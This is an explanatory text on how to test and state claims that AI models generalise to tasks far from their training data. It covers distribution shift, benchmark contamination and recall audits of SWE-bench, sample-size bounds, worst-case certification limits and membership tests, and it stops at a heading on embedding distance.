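# Generalisation of AI capabilities to tasks far from the training data: how to test it and how to state the result

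## What it means for a task to be far from a model's training data

In machine learning, generalisation is a model's success on cases other than those it learned from. A language model learns from a very large amount of text and code. Its developer or an outside group tests it on a few hundred or a few thousand tasks, and users then give it tasks that nobody tested. A *generalisation claim* is the claim that a result on observed tasks will also hold on unobserved ones. A firm that buys a coding model because of its benchmark score makes such a claim, at least implicitly.

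How much to trust a claim that a model generalises depends on how the test tasks differ from its training data. A task is *out of distribution* when it is rare or absent in that data. It is *far out of distribution* when it has a different structure from the training tasks or requires a different method, so that small changes to those tasks would not produce it.

### Three distributions and the gaps between them

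Suppose a developer trains a coding model largely on public code repositories. The *training distribution* is the mix of data and tasks the model learned from. A research group then tests the model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and requests from public Python projects, each requiring a patch that passes the project's tests. The *evaluation distribution* is the mix of tasks the test items came from. A payments company then uses the model on its own private code, with in-house libraries and terse tickets. The *deployment distribution* is the mix of tasks the model is or will be used for. *Distribution shift* is any difference between two of these distributions.

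The gap between training and evaluation determines how unfamiliar the test was. The gap between evaluation and deployment determines the test's *external validity*, the degree to which its result holds outside the setting where it was measured. The payments company cares most about the gap between training and deployment, and a benchmark score is evidence about that gap only through the other two. If the test is close to the training data and the company's code is far from both, the score will overstate how well the model handles that code. A test of exotic puzzles can instead understate how well a model will do for users who want routine work.

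Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, came close to running the payments company's experiment. They collected 731 coding problems from 11 public repositories and another 276 from private code bought from start-ups. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public problems and 15.7% of the private ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Both models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the size of the drop is still notable. Unfamiliarity probably accounts for some of it, since developers' web crawls readily pick up widely used open-source code. These figures can't show how much, because the start-ups' repositories may also be harder. Deng and colleagues also gave the models human-written requirements for every problem and, where it mattered, the class and function names that the tests expected. A ticket at the payments company may come with neither, so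 even the private problems don't fully match the work a model would do there.

Things other than the inputs can also shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. On that definition, two benchmarks with the same questions but different graders are different distributions. In deployment, the distribution also includes users' goals and their interactions with the model. It changes over time as staff learn which tickets the model handles well and write their tickets accordingly, and as further training changes the model.

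### What a held-out test guarantees

The classical test of generalisation is to shuffle a dataset, train on one part and test on the rest. Both parts are then random samples from one source, and statisticians call the items independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). As in an opinion poll, the average score on the sample estimates the average over the whole source, and the estimate becomes more precise as the sample grows. This holds only if the test items were drawn at random and the model did not learn from them.

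A model's score on a sample of tasks is evidence only about further tasks drawn from the same source. Similarly, a good poll of Lyon is no evidence about Naples unless there is a separate reason to think the two cities vote alike. Anyone claiming that a model's performance generalises to tasks from a different source has to give such a reason.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 400 papers that test generalisation. Scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language-understanding tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year. Over the same years, researchers repeatedly found that models with top scores on random splits failed on text from another genre or topic, on longer sequences, or on a slightly different wording of the same problem. Scores can mislead even on data from the same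 source when everyone reuses one fixed split. Hupkes and colleagues cite work in which models did much worse on fresh random splits than their published scores on the standard one.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

For an input *x* and its correct output *y*, a distribution over tasks factors as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y|x) gives the correct output for that input. Shifts are commonly named according to which factor changed.

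In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct answer to any given input stays the same. For example, a benchmark's bug reports might concern Python libraries, while a company's concern a payment system written in Go. The change in inputs doesn't affect what counts as a correct fix for a given report and codebase. A model with a fully general method would therefore lose no accuracy, however much the inputs changed.

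In *label shift*, how often each answer is correct changes, but the kinds of inputs that go with each answer stay the same. Suppose the model sorts incoming reports into genuine bugs and user mistakes. If half the reports in public projects are genuine bugs but only a tenth of the company's are, a model trained on the public reports will classify too many of the company's user mistakes as bugs.

*Concept shift* is a change in the right answer to the same input. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good, so that a model trained on older text misreads the sentiment of a review. In code, public projects may raise an error when a record is missing, while a company's rule is to return an empty record, so the same ticket calls for a different patch. More training on public code does not help with this and could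 make it worse, so someone has to give the model the company's rule.

Papers use these terms differently. Hupkes and colleagues classify shifts by whether p(x) or p(y|x) changes. They call a change in p(y|x) "label shift", which is concept shift in the terms above, and a change in both "full shift". Moving from a public benchmark to a private codebase is probably a full shift in most cases.

### Near and far

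These names describe what changed but not how far the new task is from the old ones. Some tasks are new items of a known kind, some combine known parts in a new way, and some need a method the model has not practised. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built mathematics problems for each of these cases, with matching training problems.

A test task can be a new item of a kind the model has trained on. For example, a model trains on counting the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon, and is then tested on counting them in a twelve-sided figure. The test uses the same procedure but takes more steps.

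For a new combination of skills, the model trains separately on finding greatest common divisors of whole numbers and on finding the roots of polynomials. The test problem, which requires both skills, is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The polynomials factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

A task can be far from the training data because it requires a new method. For example, the model trains on questions such as how many five-letter words one can form from three *c*'s, two *a*'s and two *t*'s, which can be solved by working through the cases. The test asks how many words of length *n* one can form from three letters, each available *n* − 1 times. Working through the cases becomes impractical as *n* grows. The shorter method is to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which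 gives 3ⁿ − 3.

Sun and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on about a thousand problems per setting. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles of the same kind. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Accuracy on individual skills improved, in one case by nearly 70 points, but accuracy on problems that combined those skills mostly rose by only a few points or not at all. On problems that needed a new method, accuracy often stayed at zero after training. In one family of problems, on the rank of matrices, it fell by 30 points from the untrained model's 70%, apparently because training reinforced the familiar method.

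Results from one small, dated model cannot settle how current systems behave. They do give a reason to treat the cases separately, since success on harder problems of a known kind was a poor guide to success on the rest. Sun and colleagues controlled the thousand training problems but not the model's earlier training data, so "new method" means new relative to those problems. The model scored 70% before this training, which suggests that some of the methods were not new to it.

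*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet, set out a similar series of levels earlier: local generalisation (tolerating expected variations within a fixed context), broad generalisation (handling a wide category of tasks without further human help) and extreme generalisation. The essay also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developer. This matters for benchmarks because a developer who knows which tests are coming can prepare a model for them, and the items will then be new to the model only in a limited sense.

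### Why the boundary is blurred

When a model is trained on much of the internet, nobody can say exactly where its training distribution ends. Developers often keep the data private, which, as Hupkes and colleagues point out, makes it hard to establish whether a supposedly novel test word was novel. Even when the data is public, its volume makes this hard to check. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) gets a clear case only by using a toy model, trained from scratch, letter by letter, on simple machine-written stories. These stories are expected to contain no misspellings, so a typo is wholly outside the training data. It is hard to think of an input for which one could confidently say the same of a commercial model.

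*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. Developers filter for matching strings of text, which misses paraphrases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is open, for items with the same content as a test item but different wording. For example, one benchmark exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a function that does this with different names and layout. They found at least one such duplicate for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

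The effect also extends to items without a duplicate. When the team trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short narratives, accuracy on the *other* half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective stories stayed near 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning gains that extend to held-out items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective stories from the start, and a test at that level detects little change. Training on the Python exercises did improve results on a related benchmark, from 55% to 67%. Still, holding out half of a benchmark separates those items only from the other half, and Spiesberger and colleagues write that "True hold-out has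 never been tried".

If developers bring every common task into the training distribution, users with common tasks get good results and need not care whether the generalisation behind them is shallow. Spiesberger and colleagues accept much of this argument, but ask that developers who do this state openly that the usual separation of training and test data no longer holds. The argument does little for the payments company, because its in-house libraries exist nowhere else and a claim based on coverage applies only to the tasks covered.

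### Where a high score can come from

A model can solve a test item by recalling the item or material around it, by using a shortcut that happens to work on the test, or by applying a general method. All three produce the same score, but they differ in how well they are likely to work in deployment. Recalling public projects doesn't help with private code, and a shortcut works only as long as the pattern behind it persists.

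The standard example of a shortcut comes from tests of inference, where a model reads two sentences and must decide whether the first implies or contradicts the second. Hupkes and colleagues describe studies in which models did well when given only the second sentence. The crowdworkers who wrote the items tended to use negation in contradictions, and the models learned this pattern. Randomly splitting the items into training and test sets cannot reveal the shortcut, because the same workers' habits appear in both sets. Models that relied on it did poorly on inference datasets from other sources.

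There is direct evidence of recall in the coding example. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models fragments of the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, without access to any code, and had human experts check the replies for details that were not in the prompt. Every model tested produced such details on more than 65% of the items, including at least the names of the affected files or functions. On more than 18% of the items, each model could reproduce parts of the actual patch or tests.

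Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories by renaming files and functions consistently, reordering definitions and rewriting code near the bug, all without changing how the program behaves. Across four models, the share of issues solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 46.8% to 35.6%. (They tested the model with the largest fall only on the 300 items with the strongest signs of leakage.) Renaming caused most of the fall. Odd names may make code harder for anybody to read, so the researchers repeated the exercise on 110 issues that postdate GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. So few successes are weak evidence of no effect, but the result suggests that familiarity caused the earlier fall. GPT-5.4-mini kept about three quarters of its original score in the first test, so most of its successes there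 did not depend on familiar names.

### Capability and propensity

A *task family* is the set of tasks a claim covers, and a *capability* is a model's performance over a task family, summarised by a stated rule such as the average or the worst case. A *propensity* is what a model is inclined to do when it could do otherwise. For example, a coding model's ability to find security holes is a capability, while its tendency to report or exploit them is a propensity. The claims discussed here are about capability, and propensity matters only where it distorts the measurement.

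Sun and colleagues examined the written reasoning behind wrong answers that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave on matrix problems. As the problems got harder, the share of the text spent on calculation fell from roughly 65% to below 40%, and guesses about the answer took its place. When the model did calculate, its steps were more often correct on the harder problems. Part of the low score therefore reflects a tendency to guess, and treating it as inability will understate what the model can do.

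The *harness*, the software around a model during a test (prompts, tools, memory, limits on time and cost), can also hide a capability. DeepSeek-v4-Flash needed about 100 actions per issue in the disguised repositories, compared with 46 in the originals. Chen and colleagues allowed 250 actions, but under a cap of 50 the model would presumably have scored much worse on the same work.

### The order of work

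Anyone making or judging a generalisation claim should first specify the target task family, the harness and who will use the model. For the payments company, the target is work on its own tickets and code, since "software engineering" is too broad. The next step is to estimate how far those tasks are from the training data, for which several imperfect measures exist. One can then choose or build tests that are about as far from the training data as the target tasks are, and use the results to predict performance on untested tasks. That prediction has to be checked against real work, which the company can do by counting the patches its engineers accept over a few weeks of actual tickets. The claim should be worded after this check, and should state the tasks and conditions it covers.

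## What a finite set of tests can prove

Suppose the payments company runs a coding model on a few hundred of its tickets and counts how many the model solves. The company wants to know how the model will do on the tickets it was not tested on. Probability theory gives fairly exact answers, which depend heavily on what the company wants to claim.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, state the problem in general form. An *item* is a single test case, such as one ticket. A *task* is a probability distribution over items together with a *judge*, a rule that turns the model's output into a score. Here the score is a loss between 0 (right) and 1 (wrong), and the model's *risk* on a task is its average loss on that task. The summary that defines a capability can be the *risk profile*, which lists the model's risk on every task, or only the largest of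 those risks, which is the risk on the model's worst task.

An *evaluation protocol* is a procedure for choosing items, running the model on them and estimating the summary from the scores. The evaluator may choose each item based on earlier scores, but cannot retrain the model or look inside it. A protocol works if, for any model, its estimate falls within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05.

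### Random items from one source

The simplest case is a single source, say the company's archive of last year's tickets. Let p be the share of the whole archive that the model would solve, and p̂ the share it solves in a random sample of n tickets. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance of a misleading sample:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²). A margin of 5 points therefore needs about 740 random tickets, and a margin of 1 point needs 25 times as many, roughly 18,400. A benchmark of 500 items, the size of SWE-bench Verified, gives a margin of about 6 points if its items are random draws.

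The formula does not depend on the size of the archive or on any property of the model, so a sample of 740 works equally well whether the archive holds ten thousand tickets or ten million, and whether the model memorises or reasons. The inequality is also conservative. The usual normal approximation requires about 385 tickets when the success rate is near 50%, and fewer when it is close to 0 or 100%.

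If the model makes no mistakes in the sample, a simpler calculation applies. If the true failure rate is r, the chance that n random items all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1% and n = 300 this is 4.9%, so a model that fails 1% of the time or more would rarely pass all 300. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1%, and in general it is about 3/n (the *rule of three*). Showing this way that a model fails less than once in a million cases would take about three million consecutive passes.

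Like any result from a held-out sample, both calculations hold only for further draws from the same source. They also require independent draws, but benchmarks often contain groups of related questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that allowing for such clusters can more than triple the standard error of a score. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to dividing the sample size by nine, so 740 clustered items might give only as much information as about 80 independent ones. The simple formula also becomes invalid if testers watch the running score and stop when it looks good. *Cer-Eval* (2025) gives a procedure that remains valid with early stopping. It adds a small term to the number of items required, but can save many items when the margin is not too small.

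A more basic difficulty is that benchmark authors seldom draw their questions at random; they collect and filter them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* deals with this by treating the questions as if they came from an infinite, unseen population. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of accuracy over the population have wider error bars because they must allow for chance in which questions ended up in the benchmark. In NIST's data, some pairs of models differed reliably on the fixed questions but not over the population. Even the wider error bars cover only questions that the same process might have produced, and researchers usually can't use that process to draw more.

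### Several environments at once

Suppose the company has 20 teams, each with its own mix of tickets, and wants to know the model's success rate on every team's tickets to within 5 percentage points. Wu and colleagues call each mix an *environment*.

If nothing links the environments, the company has to test each one separately. The 95% confidence has to cover all 20 estimates together, so each may be wrong with a probability of at most 0.05/20. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the company then needs 1,337 tickets per team, or 26,740 in all.

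No other protocol can do much better in general, and the proof uses a simple example. Each of m environments contains one item, which the model answers at random, with an error probability of either ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε. Estimating the risk in one environment to within ε requires determining which probability is correct, and that takes on the order of 1/ε² trials. Trials in one environment give no information about the others, so the total is on the order of m/ε². An evaluator who only wants the risk in the worst environment still needs on the order of m/ε² trials, because any environment might be the worst.

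Real environments usually have some tasks in common, and then one result can count for several of them. The method is *importance weighting*, which means counting each test item in proportion to how much more common its kind is in the target distribution than in the test. Let q be the mix from which the evaluator draws items and pᵢ the mix that team i meets. The evaluator multiplies the loss on each item z by the weight pᵢ(z)/q(z). A ticket that is four times as common in the team's work as in the test counts four times, and a ticket the team never meets counts for nothing. On average this gives the team's true risk μᵢ, since q cancels:

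Σ q(z) · [pᵢ(z)/q(z)] · ℓ(z) = Σ pᵢ(z) · ℓ(z) = μᵢ

Here ℓ(z) is the model's average loss on item z. The evaluator runs the model once and reuses the same scores for every team, changing only the weights.

Large weights make the estimate less precise, because a few items then decide the result. The χ²-divergence measures how large the weights get:

χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(z) · (p(z)/q(z) − 1)² = Σ p(z)²/q(z) − 1

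It is zero when the two mixes are identical and grows as p puts more of its weight on items that are rare under q. Wu and colleagues define the *χ²-radius* of a family of environments as

V = min over q of [max over i of χ²(pᵢ‖q)]

For any test mix, some environment is the worst covered. V is the divergence of that environment under the test mix that keeps it as small as possible. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since no single mix need attain it.) Wu and colleagues prove that a shared sample on the order of

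(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²

is enough to estimate all m risks. Their protocol splits the sample into blocks, averages the weighted losses within each block and reports the median of those averages, so that a few heavily weighted items cannot ruin the estimate.

If no two of the 20 teams ever handle the same ticket, the best test mix gives each team a twentieth of the items. A team's own tickets are then 20 times as common in its work as in the test, so χ² = 20 − 1 = 19 for every team, and V = 19. The factor 1 + V equals the number of teams, so sharing the sample gains nothing.

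Suppose instead that the company has 20 kinds of ticket. Each team handles five kinds in equal shares, and five teams handle each kind. In a test with equal numbers of every kind, each kind's share is 1/20, while its share of the work of a team that handles it is 1/5. The weights are therefore 4, so χ² = 4 − 1 = 3, and no other test mix does better. The factor 1 + V falls from 20 to 4.

In this tidy case the company can get the full fivefold saving by hand. It tests 268 tickets of each kind, or 5,360 in total. Each team's five kinds then supply 1,340 results, just above the 1,337 that separate testing required.

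The theorem gives only the order of magnitude of the sample size. In the proof, each block contains 8(1 + V)/ε² tickets, which is 12,800 when V = 3 and the margin ε is 5 points. If an unspecified constant in the proof is set to 1, the test needs seven blocks, or nearly 90,000 tickets. That is more than three times as many as testing the teams separately would need. V is therefore more useful for comparing test designs than for deciding how many tickets to use.

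V can also make a problem look harder than it is. Suppose a team's mix matches the test except for odd tickets that make up 0.5% of its work and one in eight million of the test items. Those tickets can change the team's risk by at most half a percentage point, yet they push the χ²-divergence to about 200. An evaluator could leave them out and widen the margin by half a percentage point. Because of cases like this, Wu and colleagues assume an extra condition when they prove that the dependence on V is unavoidable. The condition limits how much rarer an item may be in the test than in any environment. The dependence on log m is unavoidable even when V is at most 1.

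The result extends to infinitely many environments if each is close enough to one on a finite list. Distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If every environment is within ε/2 of a listed one, the two risks differ by at most ε/2, so testing the list is enough.

### Claims of the form "correct on every case"

All of these results concern averages, so they allow for rare errors. A company might want to make a worst-case claim, which allows for none, such as that a model adds amounts correctly whatever the amounts, or that its code never sends a payment twice. Random sampling cannot establish such a claim, because even a sample with no failures leaves the upper limit on the failure rate above zero. Wu and colleagues prove that, in general, choosing the tests more cleverly cannot establish it either.

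An evaluator can run a million tests to check the claim that a model correctly adds any two whole numbers below 2²⁰ (about a million). There are 2⁴⁰ such pairs, or about 1.1 trillion. One model adds every pair correctly. Another is wrong on a run of 274,877 consecutive pairs, located at a random place in the full list, and correct on the rest.

Choosing tests adaptively doesn't help, because the flawed model and the perfect one give the same correct answers, and so get the same tests, until a test lands in the run. The chance that any of the million tests does so is at most 10⁶ × 274,877 / 2⁴⁰, or one in four. So at least three times out of four, the evaluator gets a million correct answers and can't tell which model produced them. Any error count the evaluator then reports will be wrong by more than 137,000 for at least one of the two models.

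Wu and colleagues prove a general limit for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. For inputs of n bits, no protocol with T tests can reliably estimate the number of failures to within M when T(2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻². A circuit needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies in the bad run, so the flawed circuit can be small. The evaluator can therefore run more tests than there are bits in a full description of the circuit and still not get a reliable estimate. Wu and colleagues expect the same for neural networks but do not prove it.

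*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) proves a related result about how many labelled examples it takes to rule out every function in a given class except the correct one. The result applies to a simplified version of the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. If the class contains slightly larger Transformers, with one more attention head and six more internal coordinates, the number of examples can grow exponentially with input length. The extra parts are enough to build a huge number of near-copies of the correct function, each wrong only in its own block of inputs. Each example rules out at most one near-copy, so the evaluator needs an example from every block.

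This is consistent with the rule of three, because even a small error rate can produce many errors over a vast set of inputs. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also show that a manageable number of well-chosen examples can guarantee any fixed error rate. In the addition example, a million random tests without a failure limit the rate to about 3 in a million, so 3.3 million sums could still be wrong.

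Flaws built for a proof might never occur in practice, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained small Transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. They trained 150 networks each for numbers of 8, 10 and 12 bits, then checked them on up to 20,000 training pairs and up to 20,000 validation pairs, using the correct sum and every version of it with one bit flipped. Some networks that passed without a mistake still made errors on new pairs: 1 of the 150 at 8 bits, 10 at 10 bits and 44 at 12 bits.

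The ten faulty 10-bit networks made a median of five errors each on about 3.1 million test items, and no two failed on the same item. Catching all ten with 95% probability would take 3,010,601 randomly chosen items, about 96% of the test set. Testing only correct sums and flips in the three highest bits, where most errors were, cut the pool by two thirds, but catching all ten still required a large share of the remaining items. The networks are tiny, the task is artificial, and most buyers would be very happy with an error rate of one in 600,000. But the experiment shows that ordinary training can leave rare, scattered errors that nobody planted.

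Each way around the impossibility result needs something beyond a sample of inputs and outputs. If the task family is small enough, the evaluator can test all of it. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, defines a model's *zero-error horizon* as the largest problem size up to which it gets every case right. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, was tested without a calculator and had to reply with only the number. It got every product of two numbers up to 126 right but failed on 127 × 82. Two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 had the same accuracy, 98.6%, on products up to 99 × 99, but their horizons were 33 and 42. Even when every case is tested, the result holds only for the exact prompt used. Another Qwen2.5 model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43 across five ways of asking the question.

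Knowledge about the model can also allow a few tests to support a general conclusion. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, each of which selects some of the input bits and returns whether the number of ones among them is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the evaluator knows that the model computes *some* parity function, ten random tests will expose a wrong one with a probability of 99.9%. To use the same argument for a language model, one would need grounds for believing that it either applies a correct method throughout or fails often, which was not true of the faulty addition networks.

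A third possibility is to use richer feedback than final answers. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest a trusted verifier that supplies counterexamples, or access to the model's intermediate computations. Internal access can reveal things that behaviour does not. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks with identical input–output behaviour and could tell them apart in about 17 trials by recording a single internal unit. Their result concerns how a network computes, though, not whether its answers are right.

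### What the theorems assume, and what this means for far tasks

These results do not depend on the training distribution. A random sample of 740 items from a source of tasks far from the training data measures the model's success rate on that source as precisely as a sample of 740 items would for a familiar source. Contamination is an exception, because leaked items are no longer typical of further draws. Distance from the training data becomes a problem when the claim extends to sources that nobody sampled.

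Wu and colleagues' theorems on many environments assume that the evaluator fully knows the task family, including how often each item occurs in each environment. They leave other cases to future work. The payments company knows last year's tickets but not next year's. At best, it can estimate the shares of broad kinds of ticket and reweight its test to match. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that specifying a distribution over inputs does not show that future use will follow it, since what users type depends on the interface, their workflow and the model's earlier replies.

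Importance weighting also assumes that the model's score on an item is the same wherever the item occurs. This holds under covariate shift but not under concept shift. Under concept shift, the same ticket can have different right answers in two teams, so the model's score in one team can't be used to estimate its score in the other.

The weights fail where the test has no items, because the denominator of pᵢ(z)/q(z) is then zero, and no adjustment of the other scores can make up for it. Suppose 30% of the company's tickets involve an in-house library that appears in no benchmark, and the company knows that the model solves exactly 80% of the rest. Its overall success rate could be anything from 56%, if it solves none of the library tickets, to 86%, if it solves them all. Adding benchmark items that don't involve the library would not narrow this range. Mukundan and colleagues argue that the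 question in such cases is whether the decision would be justified across the whole range. If the company would adopt the model even at a success rate of 56%, it can decide without knowing how many library tickets the model solves.

One can get a guarantee for untested items by assuming a limit on how far their distribution differs from the tested one. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) gives a formula for the worst possible error rate on any distribution within a stated Hellinger distance of the tested one. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a model with a 10% error rate on the test, the formula gives at most 20% at a distance of 0.1 and about 75% at a distance of 0.5. Beyond about 0.83 it gives 100%, which is no guarantee. This includes any set of far tasks that doesn't overlap with the test, since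 its distance is 1.

If a claim concerns only far tasks and the test contains none of them, the results are compatible with any success rate from 0 to 100%. Narrowing that range requires either testing some far tasks or assuming a link between the tested and untested tasks, for instance that both require the same skill. Even a small sample of far tasks can narrow the range considerably. If the company ran the model on 60 random tickets that involve its in-house library, Hoeffding's inequality would give the success rate on those tickets to within about 18 points, and the range for the overall rate would shrink from 30 points to about 11.

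## Measuring how far a test task lies from the training data

Before the payments company can test a model on far tasks, it has to work out which of its tasks are far from the training data. There is no single accepted measure of this distance. Some methods check for contamination, which means that particular test items were in the training data. Others estimate how much one set of tasks differs from another. An evaluator needs both kinds, because an item can be absent from the training data and still closely resemble thousands of items in it.

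### Text overlap

The simplest check is to search the training data for long runs of words from each test item, say 13 in a row. This requires the training data, so outsiders can't do it for most commercial models. The search also flags harmless matches, such as a licence notice or a common error message, and misses reworded items. It misses translated copies too, as *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) points out. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes experiments in which other near-copies, masked or noisy versions of test items, raised scores almost as much as clean data from the same domain.

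If the training data is secret, an evaluator can instead count public material similar to the test task. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) counted the GitHub repositories tagged with various programming languages. There were 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck (a deliberately awkward language with eight commands) and 11 for Shakespeare, whose programs take the form of plays. A model has therefore probably seen far more Python than Brainfuck. But a public count leaves out any training data that developers bought or generated.

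### Membership tests

A membership test checks a model's behaviour for signs that it trained on the test material. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on, but the effect on any one text is small, so the better methods combine evidence from many texts. In LLM Dataset Inference, the evaluator uses these probabilities to compute several scores for the benchmark and for a reference set that the model has certainly not seen, then tests whether the scores differ between the two sets. This requires access to the model's token probabilities and a reference set of the same kind as the benchmark.

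Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried this and two other methods on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. Dataset Inference gave 28 correct verdicts out of 32 in one group of tests on small open models, but it gave false alarms when the reference set differed in style or content from the benchmark. CoDeC, another of the methods, flagged all 32 sets in that group as seen, although the models had trained on only half of them.

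A negative verdict may only mean that the test was weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest leaked share of a benchmark that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

α ≈ 2.486 / (g·√m)

Here m is the number of items tested and g is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations of the unseen items' scores. With g = 0.5 and 500 items, α is about 22%. If 50 of the 500 items had leaked, the test would miss the leak about 70% of the time. Detecting a leak of 5% would take about 9,900 items. The formula is only a first approximation, and the small sample sizes it gave were unreliable in all nine settings where Shihab and colleagues could test them properly.

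They also recommend training a classifier to distinguish the seen set from the unseen set using only the text. If it succeeds, the sets differ for reasons unrelated to the model's training, and the membership test may be detecting only that difference. Six of their own comparisons failed this check.

### Recall and the audit of SWE-bench Verified

An evaluator with only ordinary access to a model can give it a task's identifier, or a fragment of the task, and see whether it supplies the rest. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) used this method, with GPT-5 probing GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, correct patch and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details that it had not included in its prompts. One judge model rated the replies, another checked that GPT-5 had not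 revealed too much, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

Gemini 3 Flash was given only the identifier of a task from Django, a widely used web framework, and reproduced details of the description and the patch, including the new pattern for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. All the models tested had therefore been trained on at least some of the tasks. OpenAI gave examples but no rate, so its audit doesn't show how much of the benchmark each model could reproduce.

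A model's failure to recall an item is weak evidence that it never saw the item, since training can improve performance without making the model able to reproduce the text. A model can also seem to recall an answer that it has inferred. *Agentless* (2024) reports that around half the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, state which file needs editing. Even where the prompt doesn't name the file, as in the replies that Chen and colleagues counted, a model might guess it from the description of the bug.

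OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. Because of how the 138 tasks were chosen, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the other 362.

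Recall makes a score too high as an estimate of performance on unfamiliar code, while tests that reject correct patches make it too low. These errors don't simply cancel out, because a model that has memorised the original patch may also reproduce the names that the flawed tests require. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a remark that Django might have added it around version 4.1. If models could pass the 82 flawed tasks only with such knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so further gains could easily have come from exposure to the benchmark. A high score still shows that a model can produce working patches for well-known Python projects, but it is poor evidence of how the model would perform on the payments company's private code.

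OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it found fewer and milder cases of recall there. It withdrew the recommendation in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks had lax tests that accepted incomplete fixes. A benchmark can therefore be less contaminated than its predecessor and still measure capability poorly.

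### Items newer than the model

A model can't have trained on a task written after its training ended. Recent tasks therefore give outside testers good protection against exact copies in the training data, and using them requires only reliable dates. The tasks need to be newer than the model's last training, which may have ended after its advertised knowledge cutoff.

A recent date does not show how far an item is from the training data. For example, a bug report filed tomorrow could be almost identical to many older ones. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) makes the same point about benchmarks that keep adding new problems.

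A lower score on recent items does not measure contamination either. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini did far worse on recent issues than on SWE-bench Verified, even when they disguised the older repositories. The recent issues came from a different benchmark, so much of the gap may reflect harder tasks.

### Distance between embeddings

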